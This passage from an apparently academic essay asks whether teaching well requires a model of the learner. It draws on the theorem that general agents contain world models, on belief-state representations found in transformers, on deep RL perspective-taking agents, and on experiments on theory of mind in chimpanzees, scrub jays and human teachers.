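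Widening the range has its limits. The 46-gigabyte table would pass every test that the ten-node layout allows, and Butterfill and Apperly imagine a demon that knows everyone's past behaviour and every regularity in it, and so could predict what people will do without any theory of mind. Nobody ever observes a teacher's behaviour in all possible situations. An experiment samples some of them, and the teacher's internal workings help determine what it will do in the rest. Li and colleagues say the crucial question is often whether a system's good performance will carry over to cases unlike those in the test. Even someone who cares only about behaviour therefore has a reason to find out what information a teacher has about the learner and whether the teacher uses it. On this view, it matters less whether the teacher also searches through hypotheses, because if two teachers would give the same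 advice to every learner on every graph, searching may only make one of them slower.

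## Whether good performance requires a model of the other agent

If a teacher needed a model of the learner to teach well, any good enough teacher would have one, and it would hardly matter whether theory of mind is anything more than good enough behaviour. The best argument that teaching well requires a model is based on the range of problems a system can handle. One rule or table may be enough for one kind of problem, but a system that handles many different problems in the same environment would need a new one for each. At some point, it seems, these rules and tables must together amount to knowledge of the environment.

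Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this argument into a theorem. They contrast it with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations because the world itself serves as the model. They also think it improves on the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which supposedly proved that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. The older theorem counts the controller's policy as the model, even if it takes the same action in every state.

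### Recovering a world from an agent's choices

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent sees the state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences, and a goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. This is the regret bound, and a perfect agent has a $\delta$ of 0.

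Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door with probability 0.3, and a researcher wants to infer this number from the robot's choices alone. The researcher sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways. It succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens on at most $k$ of its next ten pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens on more than $k$ of them. The first button press commits the robot to one of the two.

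| $k$ | Probability of at most $k$ openings | Probability of more than $k$ | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

A perfect robot switches to red when $k$ reaches 3, and 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. A robot that only has to do half as well as the best possible might switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. In general, the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

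$$\big|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With ten pushes, the goal has depth 21, and the estimate from a perfect robot is off by at most about 0.14. With a thousand pushes, the maximum error falls to about 0.014. For any $\delta$ below 1, this maximum shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model built into its policy if it maintains its modest success rate over long enough goals.

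Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent violated the theorem's assumptions because it failed completely on some goals at every depth they tested. The average error still fell with depth at about the predicted rate, so the method seems to require only good average performance.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent with only immediate goals put no limit on any transition probability, even if every choice is perfect. To open the door on the next step, the robot only has to know that pushing works better than its other options. That could be true whether pushing works 30% of the time or 90%.

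### From environments to minds

To apply the theorem to a teacher, we would have to treat the learner as the teacher's environment, with the learner's knowledge as part of the state and the teacher's advice as the actions. Several of the theorem's assumptions then fail.

Most seriously, the theorem requires a fully observed environment, and a teacher cannot see what the learner knows. Leaving the learner's knowledge out of the state doesn't help, because the theorem also assumes that the current state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next, and two learners at the same node will go different ways if they know different edges. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

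The method also relies on repetition. The robot can go back to the door and push again, but a learner who has heard about A-D doesn't forget it, so the teacher can't try the same advice ten times on the same state of knowledge. The teacher in the graph task also has only one aim and gives each learner one piece of advice, so it is much more like the agent with immediate goals than the general agent of the theorem.

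Even if all the assumptions held, the result would be a set of transition probabilities. For a teacher, these would describe how learners in each state of knowledge respond to advice, but not what the current learner knows, just as someone can know the odds in a card game without knowing the opponent's hand.

### When the state is hidden

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to hidden states and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below 1/2. The proof requires the agent to know the odds but not which state it is in, so the extension helps the argument about minds less than it seems to. The agent works out at the start which of two alternatives is more likely, and can then act at random for as long as it takes. Because the goals concern the true states, even an agent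 that sees nothing can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes adds that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not have to know the underlying world.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to the teacher's problem by asking what an agent has to remember. The tasks are bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions, and the agent has to do well only on average. Suppose that two histories end with the same observation, but a bet will succeed with probability 0.75 after one and 0.25 after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories has to bet the same way after both. It will win half the time on average, when it could have won three quarters of the time. An agent that performs well must therefore remember enough to distinguish histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

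The same reasoning applies to the small graph with E at 5. After the learner takes S-A-C, the best advice is A-D, which gains 2. After S-A-D, the learner already knows A-D, and the best advice is S-B or B-E, each with an expected gain of 1/3. With a prior of 1/2 for each edge, S-A-D is twice as common as S-A-C. A teacher who can't tell these two paths apart does best by always revealing A-D, but this achieves only three quarters of the possible gain. So even a single-purpose teacher needs some information about the learner to do as well as possible here.

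But the teacher would only have to remember the path, not estimate from it what the learner knows, and might not even need the whole path. On the ten-node graph in the task instructions, revealing 5-7 is the right advice after six different paths. A teacher with no other task could treat all six alike, although they are evidence of different knowledge. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) works out a reduced record of this kind for a special case with two actions. The record preserves the difference in cost between the actions for every goal, and the choice depends only on that.

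Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test. A teacher who also had to predict each learner's route under new rewards would have a reason to distinguish the six paths. The argument from breadth therefore has some force, but it depends on the kind of breadth. Teaching on a million graphs may require less of a model of the learner than using what one learner knows in three different tasks.

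### Recoverable or represented?

Nayebi also proved that simple bets don't generally reveal the probabilities an agent assigns to events. An agent bets the same way whether it thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. To find the probability, a researcher has to offer the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with various known odds, and see at which odds it switches.

In the graph task, the rewards can serve as the lotteries. After the path S-A-C, A-D is a sure gain of 2, while B-E is a gamble that gains $E-2$ if the learner knows S-B but not B-E. If the teacher assigns this probability $\pi$ (and thinks the reverse case no more likely), it should switch from A-D to B-E once the reward at E exceeds $2 + 2/\pi$. For the Bayes Optimal Teacher with a prior of 1/2, $\pi$ is 1/3 and the switch comes at 8. A researcher could therefore recover the 1/3 without examining the teacher's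 internal workings, by raising the reward at E step by step until the teacher switches.

However, a teacher following the rule "reveal B-E if its end node is worth more than 8, and otherwise A-D" would yield the same 1/3. The number accurately describes this teacher's choices, but the teacher need not represent any probability internally. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

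A defender of the argument from breadth could reply that the rule works for one path on one graph with one prior. Covering every path and graph this way would take an enormous lookup table. A system without room for that table could save a lot of storage by computing several answers from one estimate of what the learner knows. This is a good reason to expect a shared internal state in a system that is both versatile and compact. But it depends on a storage limit, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues does not include, and it makes a shared state likely rather than necessary.

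### What trained networks contain

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) gave an early answer to whether training produces such states in networks with memory. They trained each network on many short tasks of one kind, such as predicting the tosses of a coin whose bias changed from task to task. An ideal Bayesian predicting the coin has to remember only how many heads and tails have come up. On ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian ideal.

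Mikulik and colleagues trained additional networks to translate between the internal states of the trained network and those of the Bayesian ideal, then checked whether the translated states gave the right outputs. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian ideal worked well, but the reverse often didn't. The researchers suspect that the trained networks remembered more than they needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give a Bayesian the same counts but may leave a network in two different states, and a translation from the counts alone can't recover which state the network was in.

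A close match after translation doesn't necessarily show that a network has learned the Bayesian computation. On the gambling tasks, even the untrained networks' states matched the Bayesian ones closely. A large random network can scramble its inputs without losing them, and a flexible enough translator can then compute the counts from the scrambled inputs. The training objective also matters. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed it and produced agents that, unlike Bayes-optimal agents, were sensitive to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge.

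In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer would update a posterior over the three states after every symbol. Plotted as points in a triangle, these posteriors form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues found the same fractal in a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional final activity. They used only a linear readout, which has much less capacity than a nonlinear one to compute the posteriors itself. When they shuffled which posterior went with which input, the pattern collapsed, so the fitting procedure had not created it.

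In a second process, some posteriors give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. The network was trained only to predict the next symbol, yet it represented these posteriors differently. Distances between its internal states closely followed the distances between posteriors ($R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but followed the distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (0.31). This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activity from all the layers.

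Several later papers built on this result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes an algorithm by which attention, which lets a transformer draw on earlier symbols, could carry out a constrained form of the updating. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text shaped by a hidden variable with eight possible values, and a linear readout recovered a noisy version of the ideal observer's posterior. Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows the true values of its hidden variables. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet confirm the belief-state interpretation for such text.

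### Posteriors about several agents

The hidden variables in those experiments didn't belong to agents. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) came closer by training transformers on the joint output of two simple automata, each of which had a hidden memory and responded to what the other had just done. A linear readout of the network's activity recovered the ideal posterior about each automaton almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.992), and the two posteriors occupied separate parts of that activity.

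The network's predictions also depended on these encoded posteriors. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the activity that encoded the posterior about one automaton with the activity for a different history. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to the Bayesian predictions for the edited posterior, although the intervention was less effective for some other processes they tried.

For three automata that pass messages in a ring, separate posteriors need 24 dimensions, while a joint posterior needs 728. The trained network's activity stayed close to the smaller representation. But this reduction depends on what the network can observe. When the researchers hid some of the automata's outputs in another experiment, the ideal observer had to track how the hidden memories were related. That took about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the networks' activity also spread over more dimensions.

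In the graph task too, a teacher can have an accurate posterior for every edge and still give the wrong advice. After S-A-C, the learner may know S-B or B-E, but not both. A teacher who stored a separate probability for each edge and treated them as independent would put the probability that the learner knows S-B but not B-E at 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9, when it is really 1/3. With E at 10, this teacher would value revealing B-E at 16/9 instead of 8/3, and would wrongly reveal A-D.

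These are the clearest cases so far of networks that carry information about another system's hidden state and use it. They don't show theory of mind, because the automata have memories but don't know or believe anything. The transformers were also small and trained on artificial sequences that they could predict well only by tracking the hidden memories.

### Good predictions without the expected model

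A model that researchers can read out of a network may still be a bad one. Ehrlich and colleagues cite findings that such models can be incoherent (Vafa et al., 2024) and that networks may fail to maintain them (Pereira and Zuidema, 2026). In the graph task, a teacher with an incoherent model could easily give good advice, because many posteriors lead to the same choice. With E at 5, the teacher could put $\pi$ at 0.1 one day and 0.6 the next, on the same evidence, and still give good advice both times.

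In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a task modelled on experiments with chimpanzees. They used plain reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A subordinate agent moves around a grid that contains a piece of food and a dominant agent. The subordinate loses 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant can see the food, and gains 1,000 points if the dominant can't. The most successful agent ate the food in 93% of the cases in which it should have, and left it alone in 99% of the cases in which it shouldn't have eaten it.

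Labash and colleagues trained four kinds of agent, which differed in whether their vision and their movements were relative to their own position or to a fixed map. In three of the four, a linear probe could reliably decode from the agent's internal activity whether the dominant saw the food. These agents may have got that information from a simple geometric rule. The dominant has a 180-degree field of view and there are no obstacles, so it sees the food whenever the food is on the side it faces. To work this out, the agent only has to compare two positions along one axis.

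The agent doesn't have to predict what the dominant will do, either, because the dominant never acts and the rules of the task impose the penalty. If a lamp had lit half of the grid, and the agent had lost 1,000 points for eating food in the light, it could have learned the same policy.

A comparison within the study also suggests that judging what the dominant could see was not the main difficulty. Networks trained only to make this judgement passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training when given a fixed map, but reached only about 83% after 20 rounds when given a self-centred view. Yet the agent with the self-centred view and movements did best in the full task. Labash and colleagues point out that such an agent can reach the food using simple heuristics, such as moving forward when the food is straight ahead.

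Psychologists call working out what someone else can see level 1 perspective taking. Labash and colleagues put their agents at "level 0" because the agents needed thousands of episodes of training on the task they were tested on, whereas children and chimpanzees solve level 1 tasks without training. Adding a wall could help show what the agents had learned, because an agent that relied on which way the dominant was facing would avoid food on that side even if the wall hid it from the dominant.

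## The same dispute about animals

The chimpanzee experiments that Labash and colleagues turned into a task for artificial agents have divided researchers for more than twenty years. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) describe one in *Chimpanzee minds*. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter put food into one of two cups between them. The subordinate then got a head start. It often went for the food if it alone had watched the hiding, but was less likely to do so if the dominant had watched too. In some trials, both animals watched the hiding and the food was then moved. The subordinate was more likely to search if the dominant had not seen the move. Hare, Call and Tomasello, who ran the experiment, concluded that chimpanzees understand what others can see.

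### Reading behaviour or reading minds

Povinelli and Vonk reject that conclusion. A subordinate could reason that the dominant was facing the food when it went into the cup, so the dominant saw the food, knows where it is, and will go after it. But the subordinate could also skip the steps about seeing and knowing, and expect any dominant that was facing the food to go after it. Either way, the subordinate holds back on the same trials. Hare and colleagues also let one dominant watch the hiding and then replaced it with another. This doesn't separate the two explanations either, because the newcomer had not been there facing the food.

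Even the simpler animal in this argument can generalise about behaviour. Povinelli and Vonk assume that chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and learn what tends to follow each one. They call this behavioural abstraction. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, likewise says that an animal without concepts of mental states might still use other abstract concepts. In her example, a chimpanzee called Al notices that it is daylight, that Bert's eyes are open and that nothing stands between Bert and a predator. If Al has a theory of mind, he infers that Bert sees the predator, which explains why Bert runs. If not, Al can predict the running directly from the same three conditions.

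More controls of the same kind would not settle the dispute. An animal can learn about another's mind only from cues it can observe, and any cue that can support an inference about knowledge can also predict behaviour without that inference. This is known as the logical problem. It also applies to the graph task, where a rule that maps paths directly to edges can give the same advice as an inference about what the learner knows.

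Povinelli and Vonk also suggest why chimpanzees seem so much like us. Humans may have inherited the older system for predicting behaviour and added a new one that explains the same behaviour in terms of mental states. Humans and chimpanzees would then act alike in many situations, and humans would attribute a theory of mind to both.

### One variable or many rules

Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading*, agrees that mind-reading starts from observable behaviour. He treats it as a special kind of behaviour-reading, since it isn't telepathy, and asks when ordinary behaviour-reading becomes mind-reading. He answers that this happens when it involves an intervening variable, an internal state that many different cues can produce and on which many different responses depend.

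Suppose four cues can each show that a rival has seen some food, and five responses should depend on whether it has. An animal with a separate rule for every pairing of cue and response needs 20 rules. An animal with one internal state for "has seen it" needs nine links, four leading into the state and five leading out. With a fifth cue, the first animal would need five more rules and the second would need one more link.

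Krupenye and Call (2019) report in *Theory of mind in animals* that many researchers consider one mind-reading mechanism a simpler explanation of apes' test results than a different behavioural rule for each test. The paper lists many different tests that apes have passed, which makes this argument attractive. For example, apes follow another individual's gaze around barriers, use visual gestures more when that individual is facing them, and prefer food that a competitor can't see.

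Povinelli and Vonk argue instead that an animal that infers mental states from categories of behaviour needs those categories too, so it has everything a behaviour-reader has plus one more variable. They accept that mental states could explain some hypothetical data more simply, but they think behavioural abstractions are enough to explain everything chimpanzees do.

I think the two sides are comparing mind-reading with different rivals.

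Whiten's count favours mindreading over a long list of separate rules, but not over behaviour-reading that has a unifying category of its own. *Snipping or Editing* (Andrews 2016) offers "detection" as such a category. A chimpanzee could learn that it gets to keep food when it goes undetected, whether it hid behind a rock or suppressed its food call. Detection need not involve a mind, since even litmus paper detects things.

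Andrews was responding to a test proposed by the philosopher Elliott Sober. In experiments by Melis and colleagues in 2006, chimpanzees stealing food preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober suggested giving the same animals both tasks close together. If a single state, such as "the competitor will notice me", causes both choices, an animal that gets one right should be more likely to get the other right. For example, if chimpanzees chose correctly 80% of the time on each task, they would get both right 64% of the time using two independent rules, but up to 80% of the time using one shared state. Andrews objects that an animal with the category of detection would show the same correlation, so the test could reveal a shared state without showing that the state is about minds.

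Some sceptics have asked for less than that. Andrews quotes a 2007 paper in which Penn and Povinelli accept that an animal has a mental-state variable if it can treat outwardly different behaviours with the same cognitive cause as one category. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) describes Whiten's criterion as the closest thing to a proposal that could settle the dispute. Whiten's criterion is close to the working definition of explicit representation, since both require a single state to serve several purposes. A category of detection could meet that definition if the animal used it to track what a particular rival had detected.

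However, the evidence for a shared state has to come from the same animal. Heyes imagines three animals that each snatch food from another animal. One does it when its victim is lying on its back, one when its victim is sexually excited, and one when its victim is chasing something. Each may have learned a different rule, in which case all they have in common is that a human observer might describe them as intending to deceive.

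The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck applies the argument about simplicity to the animal's model of others instead of the scientist's model of the animal. According to the *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015), this reveals an adaptive advantage of mind-reading. One reason to expect an advantage is that an animal with few examples to learn from may do better with nine links than with 20, much as tallying can beat regression on small samples. But a behaviour-reader with a single category of detection would also need only nine links.

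### A simulated scrub jay

Arguments about simplicity are hard to settle while the simpler explanation is only a sketch. In *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012) turned a simpler explanation of western scrub jays' behaviour into a working computer program. These jays bury, or "cache", food for later and steal from one another. If another bird watches a jay cache food, the jay often comes back when it is alone and moves the food, which researchers call re-caching. The jay appears to understand that the other bird knows where the food is.

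The simulation covered two experiments. In the first, by Emery and Clayton, seven jays cached worms in ice-cube trays, sometimes in front of another bird and sometimes alone. When they got the trays back in private a few hours later, they re-cached a larger share of the worms they had cached while watched than of the worms they had cached alone. They did the same when they had filled one tray in front of another bird and a second tray alone, and got both back together.

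In the second experiment, by Dally, Emery and Clayton, nine jays had one tray near the neighbouring cage and one further away. They re-cached more after a dominant bird had watched them than after a subordinate or no bird had. When they had been watched, they also seemed to re-cache more from the near tray, although the sample was too small for a statistical test. This last pattern is hard to explain by a learned rule, because to learn it a jay would have to remember how far each cache was from the onlooker and connect that distance with later thefts.

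The simulated bird has no record of who watched it, how near they were, or whether anyone watched at all. It remembers only where it has cached and where it has searched, with stronger memories for recent and frequent events. It has one learned rule, a preference for caching far from onlookers. Everything else follows from stress, which makes it move food:

1. An onlooker causes stress. Each time the bird buries a worm in front of one, there is a 60% chance that it digs the worm up again at once and has to find another place for it.
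2. By the end of the session, the bird remembers caching in many places that no longer contain a worm.
3. Later, when the bird is alone, it searches some of these empty places. The failures cause more stress.
4. Each time the bird does find a worm, it re-caches it if the tray has produced too many failures.

For the last step, the program calculates

$$S = \frac{A_u}{A_u + A_s}$$

where $A_u$ is the total strength of the bird's memories of failed searches in that tray and $A_s$ is the total strength of its memories of successful ones. The bird re-caches the worm if $S$ is above 0.6. If all the memories were equally strong, more than three in five searches would have to fail.

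The simulated birds reproduced the main patterns in both experiments, but Van der Vaart and colleagues had chosen the rates of memory decay and noise and the stress threshold to match the real birds' performance. They based the 60% on how often real jays moved their worms. They also assumed that a dominant onlooker causes more stress than a subordinate one, and set the chance of moving each worm at 80% for a dominant onlooker and 40% for a subordinate one, so the effect of dominance was largely to be expected.

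The effect of distance is more impressive, because no rule linked re-caching to distance. The simulated birds avoided the near tray and put only about a quarter of their worms there. Searches there therefore failed more often, which caused more stress and more re-caching. The results also depended only slightly on the exact settings.

Van der Vaart and colleagues conclude only that these experiments can be explained without assuming that jays reason about other minds. They don't rule out that jays sometimes do. They also acknowledge that other findings would need additional rules. For example, jays seem to take into account which onlooker saw which cache. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that seeing the same onlooker again might revive the memory of the stress it caused.

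### Testing the stress explanation

Because the explanation was a program, it made definite predictions, and van der Vaart and colleagues listed four. Birds that re-cache more when they get their trays back should also have moved their food more while first caching it. Re-caching should begin only after several failed searches. Birds should re-cache proportionally more from emptier trays. Any source of stress should increase re-caching, even if it is unrelated to other birds. An experimenter could test this last prediction by secretly removing some of the food.

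Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, did much the same with eight hand-raised jays. Each bird first had a session with a bowl and a tray but nothing to cache. Fifteen minutes later, it could cache up to 20 peanuts in a second tray. The birds cached about 14 on average, and the experimenters stole them all. Thirty-five minutes later, each bird received 40 new peanuts, a new tray and one of the two old trays, with the other old tray used on another trial.

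If the stress of losing food makes jays cache more, they should have cached more peanuts after finding their food missing. They didn't ($p = 0.73$), and the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlapped almost completely. The birds did seem to notice the loss, because they put a smaller share of their new caches in the tray the experimenters had emptied than in the tray that had never held food ($p = 0.007$).

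The other experiment used the same eight birds and a single tray. Each bird had one session in front of its cage partner and one in private, with ten peanut halves each time. Thom and Clayton marked the halves with different patterns of dots to tell them apart afterwards. Later that day, the birds had ten minutes alone to move food to a new tray. They retrieved a larger proportion of the peanuts they had cached while watched ($p = 0.031$) and re-cached more of them ($p = 0.010$).

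This is a problem for the simulation because the simulated bird's stress comes from failures in the tray as a whole, so it has no reason to pick out the peanuts it cached in front of an onlooker and leave others that are just as close. The evidence is not overwhelming, though, because both tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only differences in the expected direction. Thom and Clayton justify this by the earlier findings, but a two-tailed test would have given the first result a p-value of about 0.06.

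| Prediction of the simulation | What Thom and Clayton found |
|---|---|
| Birds that re-cache more later also moved food more while first caching | No difference in how much food they cached, but no count of how often they moved it |
| Re-caching starts after several failed searches | No test |
| Birds re-cache more from emptier trays | No test |
| Any source of stress increases re-caching | No increase in caching after a theft |

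A defender of the simulation could object that the theft experiment measured the caching of new food, not the re-caching of old food, and did not measure stress. The first objection has limited force because the simulation is based on the idea that the same drive produces both caching and re-caching. On the second, Thom and Clayton accept that stress might have led watched birds to move their food more often without caching more of it.

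The stress explanation fitted the original data well but failed its first direct test. That failure doesn't show that jays read minds, because a jay following the rule "move whatever you cached while another bird was present" would have produced all of Thom and Clayton's results. Such a jay would have to remember the social situation, as Thom and Clayton argue jays do, but would not need to represent what the other bird knows.

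### Later experiments with jays

Legg, Ostojić and Clayton still treated the by-product explanation as a rival after 2013, in *Caching at a distance* (2016), which studied a different species, the Eurasian jay. But researchers had begun to raise a more basic question about how reliable some of the reported effects were.

*Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies* (2017) reported that jays prefer to cache a food that an onlooker has just eaten its fill of, and so is less likely to steal. Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, point out that the jays did this even when they had not seen what the onlooker ate. They were probably responding to how it behaved while they were caching. A choice that fits another animal's desires may therefore depend on a cue in its behaviour.

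Amodio and colleagues then tested whether Eurasian jays could combine what an onlooker wanted with what it could see. In their first experiment, seven jays could cache food in a tray that the onlooker could see or in one hidden from it. If the jays combined the two, they should have put a larger share in the hidden tray when the onlooker was still hungry for that food. Instead, the median share in the hidden tray was 17% when the onlooker was hungry for the food and 50% when it was full. This difference was in the opposite direction to the prediction and was not statistically significant.

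Across five experiments, some of them replications, Amodio and colleagues found little evidence that the jays responded to either cue, let alone both. Clayton, who co-authored many of the original studies, also co-authored this one. In their commentary *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021) summarise the result as a failure by Eurasian jays to take others' viewpoints and desires into account. Samples of this size can't support so strong a conclusion, but the results do weaken the case for explaining the earlier effects by theory of mind, since some of those effects may not be real. The results don't directly affect the finding on re-caching by scrub jays, which Thom and Clayton had replicated.

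### The goggles test

Heyes proposed an experiment that would remove the usual behavioural cues. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. It can see through only one pair, and from a distance the pairs differ only in rim colour. It never sees anyone else wear either pair.

Separately, the chimpanzee learns to find food by following the advice of a person who watched the food being hidden, and to ignore a person who was out of the room. On occasional test trials, both people stay in the room, each wearing a different pair of the goggles. The rewards on these trials don't favour either person, so the chimpanzee can't learn the answer during the test. If it understands seeing, it should follow the person whose goggles it could see through.

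Both people are present and facing the food, so the usual cues are the same for each. The rims differ in colour, but the chimpanzee has never had a chance to learn how people behave in red or blue goggles, so it can rely only on its own experience. Povinelli and Vonk recommend a version with two buckets worn over the head, and say that success would make them highly confident that the animal represents the other as seeing.

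The first results with chimpanzees were mixed. They were no more likely to beg from a person, or to follow that person's gaze, when the person's visor or mask was see-through than when it was opaque. But when competing for food, they used their own experience of two screens to decide which one would hide them.

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) combined the goggles test with a test of false belief. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans. An experimenter showed each ape objects beside and then behind a cloth barrier. The barrier was opaque for 23 apes and see-through at close range for the other 24, but the two kinds looked identical from further away.

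All the apes then watched the same video. An actor sees an ape-like character, Kong, hide an object in one of two boxes, then goes behind the barrier. Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The actor comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds. An ape that thinks the actor couldn't see through the barrier should expect the actor to search the first box. Because the object is gone, the ape can't give the right answer just by looking at the object's location.

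Kano and colleagues used an eye tracker to calculate a score for each ape:

$$\frac{\text{time on first box} - \text{time on second box}}{\text{time on first box} + \text{time on second box}}$$

Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the first box than chance would predict ($p = 0.019$), while those that knew it as see-through showed no preference ($p = 0.42$). The difference between the groups was also significant ($p = 0.033$). All the apes watched the same video, so a rule about the actor's visible behaviour alone can't explain the difference.

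However, the effect is fragile. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box, which left 13 in the opaque group and 17 in the other. The apes' first looks did not show the effect. In the opaque group, seven apes looked at the first box first and six at the second, while in the other group six looked at the first box first and 11 at the second ($p = 0.46$ for the difference). Kano and colleagues reply that total looking time has given more consistent results in similar studies, and that the opaque condition reproduced their own earlier finding with apes. But other researchers have had trouble replicating this version of the false-belief test with people.

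### What could still explain the apes' looks

One possible explanation is distraction, which Heyes had raised about a similar experiment with 18-month-old infants. Infants who had worn a trick blindfold that they could see through might have found the actor's blindfold less distracting, and so been more likely to notice that the toy had gone. Kano and colleagues checked where their apes looked throughout the video and found that the groups did not differ in their attention to the moving object.

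A more persistent objection is that an ape could learn from its own experience that a barrier blocks the straight line between an eye and an object. It could then apply the familiar rule that agents search where they last had a clear line to the object, without any idea of what seeing is like. Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't exclude this. They cite a 2018 study of chimpanzees gesturing to humans in mirrors as evidence against it, because a mirror lets someone see an object outside their direct line of gaze.

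Andrews also suggests that an animal that has worn opaque goggles may have learned only that it can't do things while wearing them, and may expect the same of others. This explanation fits Kano and colleagues' barrier less well, because the apes watched objects go behind it and did not have to act from behind it themselves. A minimal theory of mind, which tracks where an agent last encountered an object, would also be enough to pass.

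Even on the line-of-sight account, the ape applies what it learned about its own view to someone else and uses the result to anticipate a search. The remaining question under the working definition is whether the same internal state also guides other choices. The failures with visors and masks are a reason to doubt that it does, since an ape with one general-purpose state for "can see" might be expected to use it when begging too. Kano and colleagues suggest that apes may be more motivated in some settings, such as competition, which would explain the failures without separate mechanisms.

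Social animals do not always pass tests of perspective-taking. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports that dogs failed to infer from their own experience what others could see.

### Teaching by simple rules

Teaching raises the same issue, because a teacher that adjusts to its pupil seems to know what the pupil lacks. Wild adult meerkats tend to bring dead scorpions to the youngest pups and more live ones to older pups, which gives the pups practice with prey they can handle. The pups' begging calls also change as they grow. In a 2006 experiment, Thornton and McAuliffe played the calls of older pups to groups whose pups were still young, and the adults brought more live prey. The adults were responding to the calls, which normally match the pups' age and skill.

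Lomas and colleagues argue that teaching need not depend on theory of mind, and this kind of case supports them. They propose comparing mechanisms by how flexible they make a teacher, and how sensitive to a pupil's needs, in choosing whom, what and how to teach. A rule tied to begging calls makes meerkats sensitive to one need that changes predictably with age. The same rule would be useless for teaching a pupil whose gaps in knowledge show only in the route it takes through an unfamiliar graph. That teacher needs a more flexible mechanism, although a rule about paths might still be enough.

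## Human and language-model teachers compared with the same models

People can teach a learner on an unfamiliar graph, but they don't all do it in the same way. The first experiment in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* used 20 graphs and a mirror image of each, which made 40 trials. The researchers rated advice by its Teaching Score, the expected gain from the chosen edge $e$ divided by the largest expected gain available on that trial:

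$$\text{Teaching Score} = \frac{U(e)}{\max_{e'} U(e')}$$

$U$ is the utility that the Bayes Optimal Teacher assigns to revealing an edge. On the small graph with E at 5, $U$ is 1 for A-D, 0.5 for B-E and 0 for S-A.

People's average scores formed two clusters. Higher scorers chose much as the Bayes Optimal Teacher would, while lower scorers chose more as a heuristic would. An earlier abstract, *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (Harootonian, Niv and colleagues, 2024), described a blend of learner-specific strategies and general heuristics. Both descriptions can be right, because assigning each person to the best-fitting model hides any switching between strategies.

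### What changes how people teach

The second and third experiments, both preregistered, tested whether people's strategies depend on the circumstances. Some practice graphs were congruent, meaning that the reward heuristic and the Bayes Optimal Teacher recommended the same edge. On incongruent graphs, the heuristic recommended a much worse edge. The small graph is congruent when E is 3, since both recommend A-D, and incongruent when E is 5.

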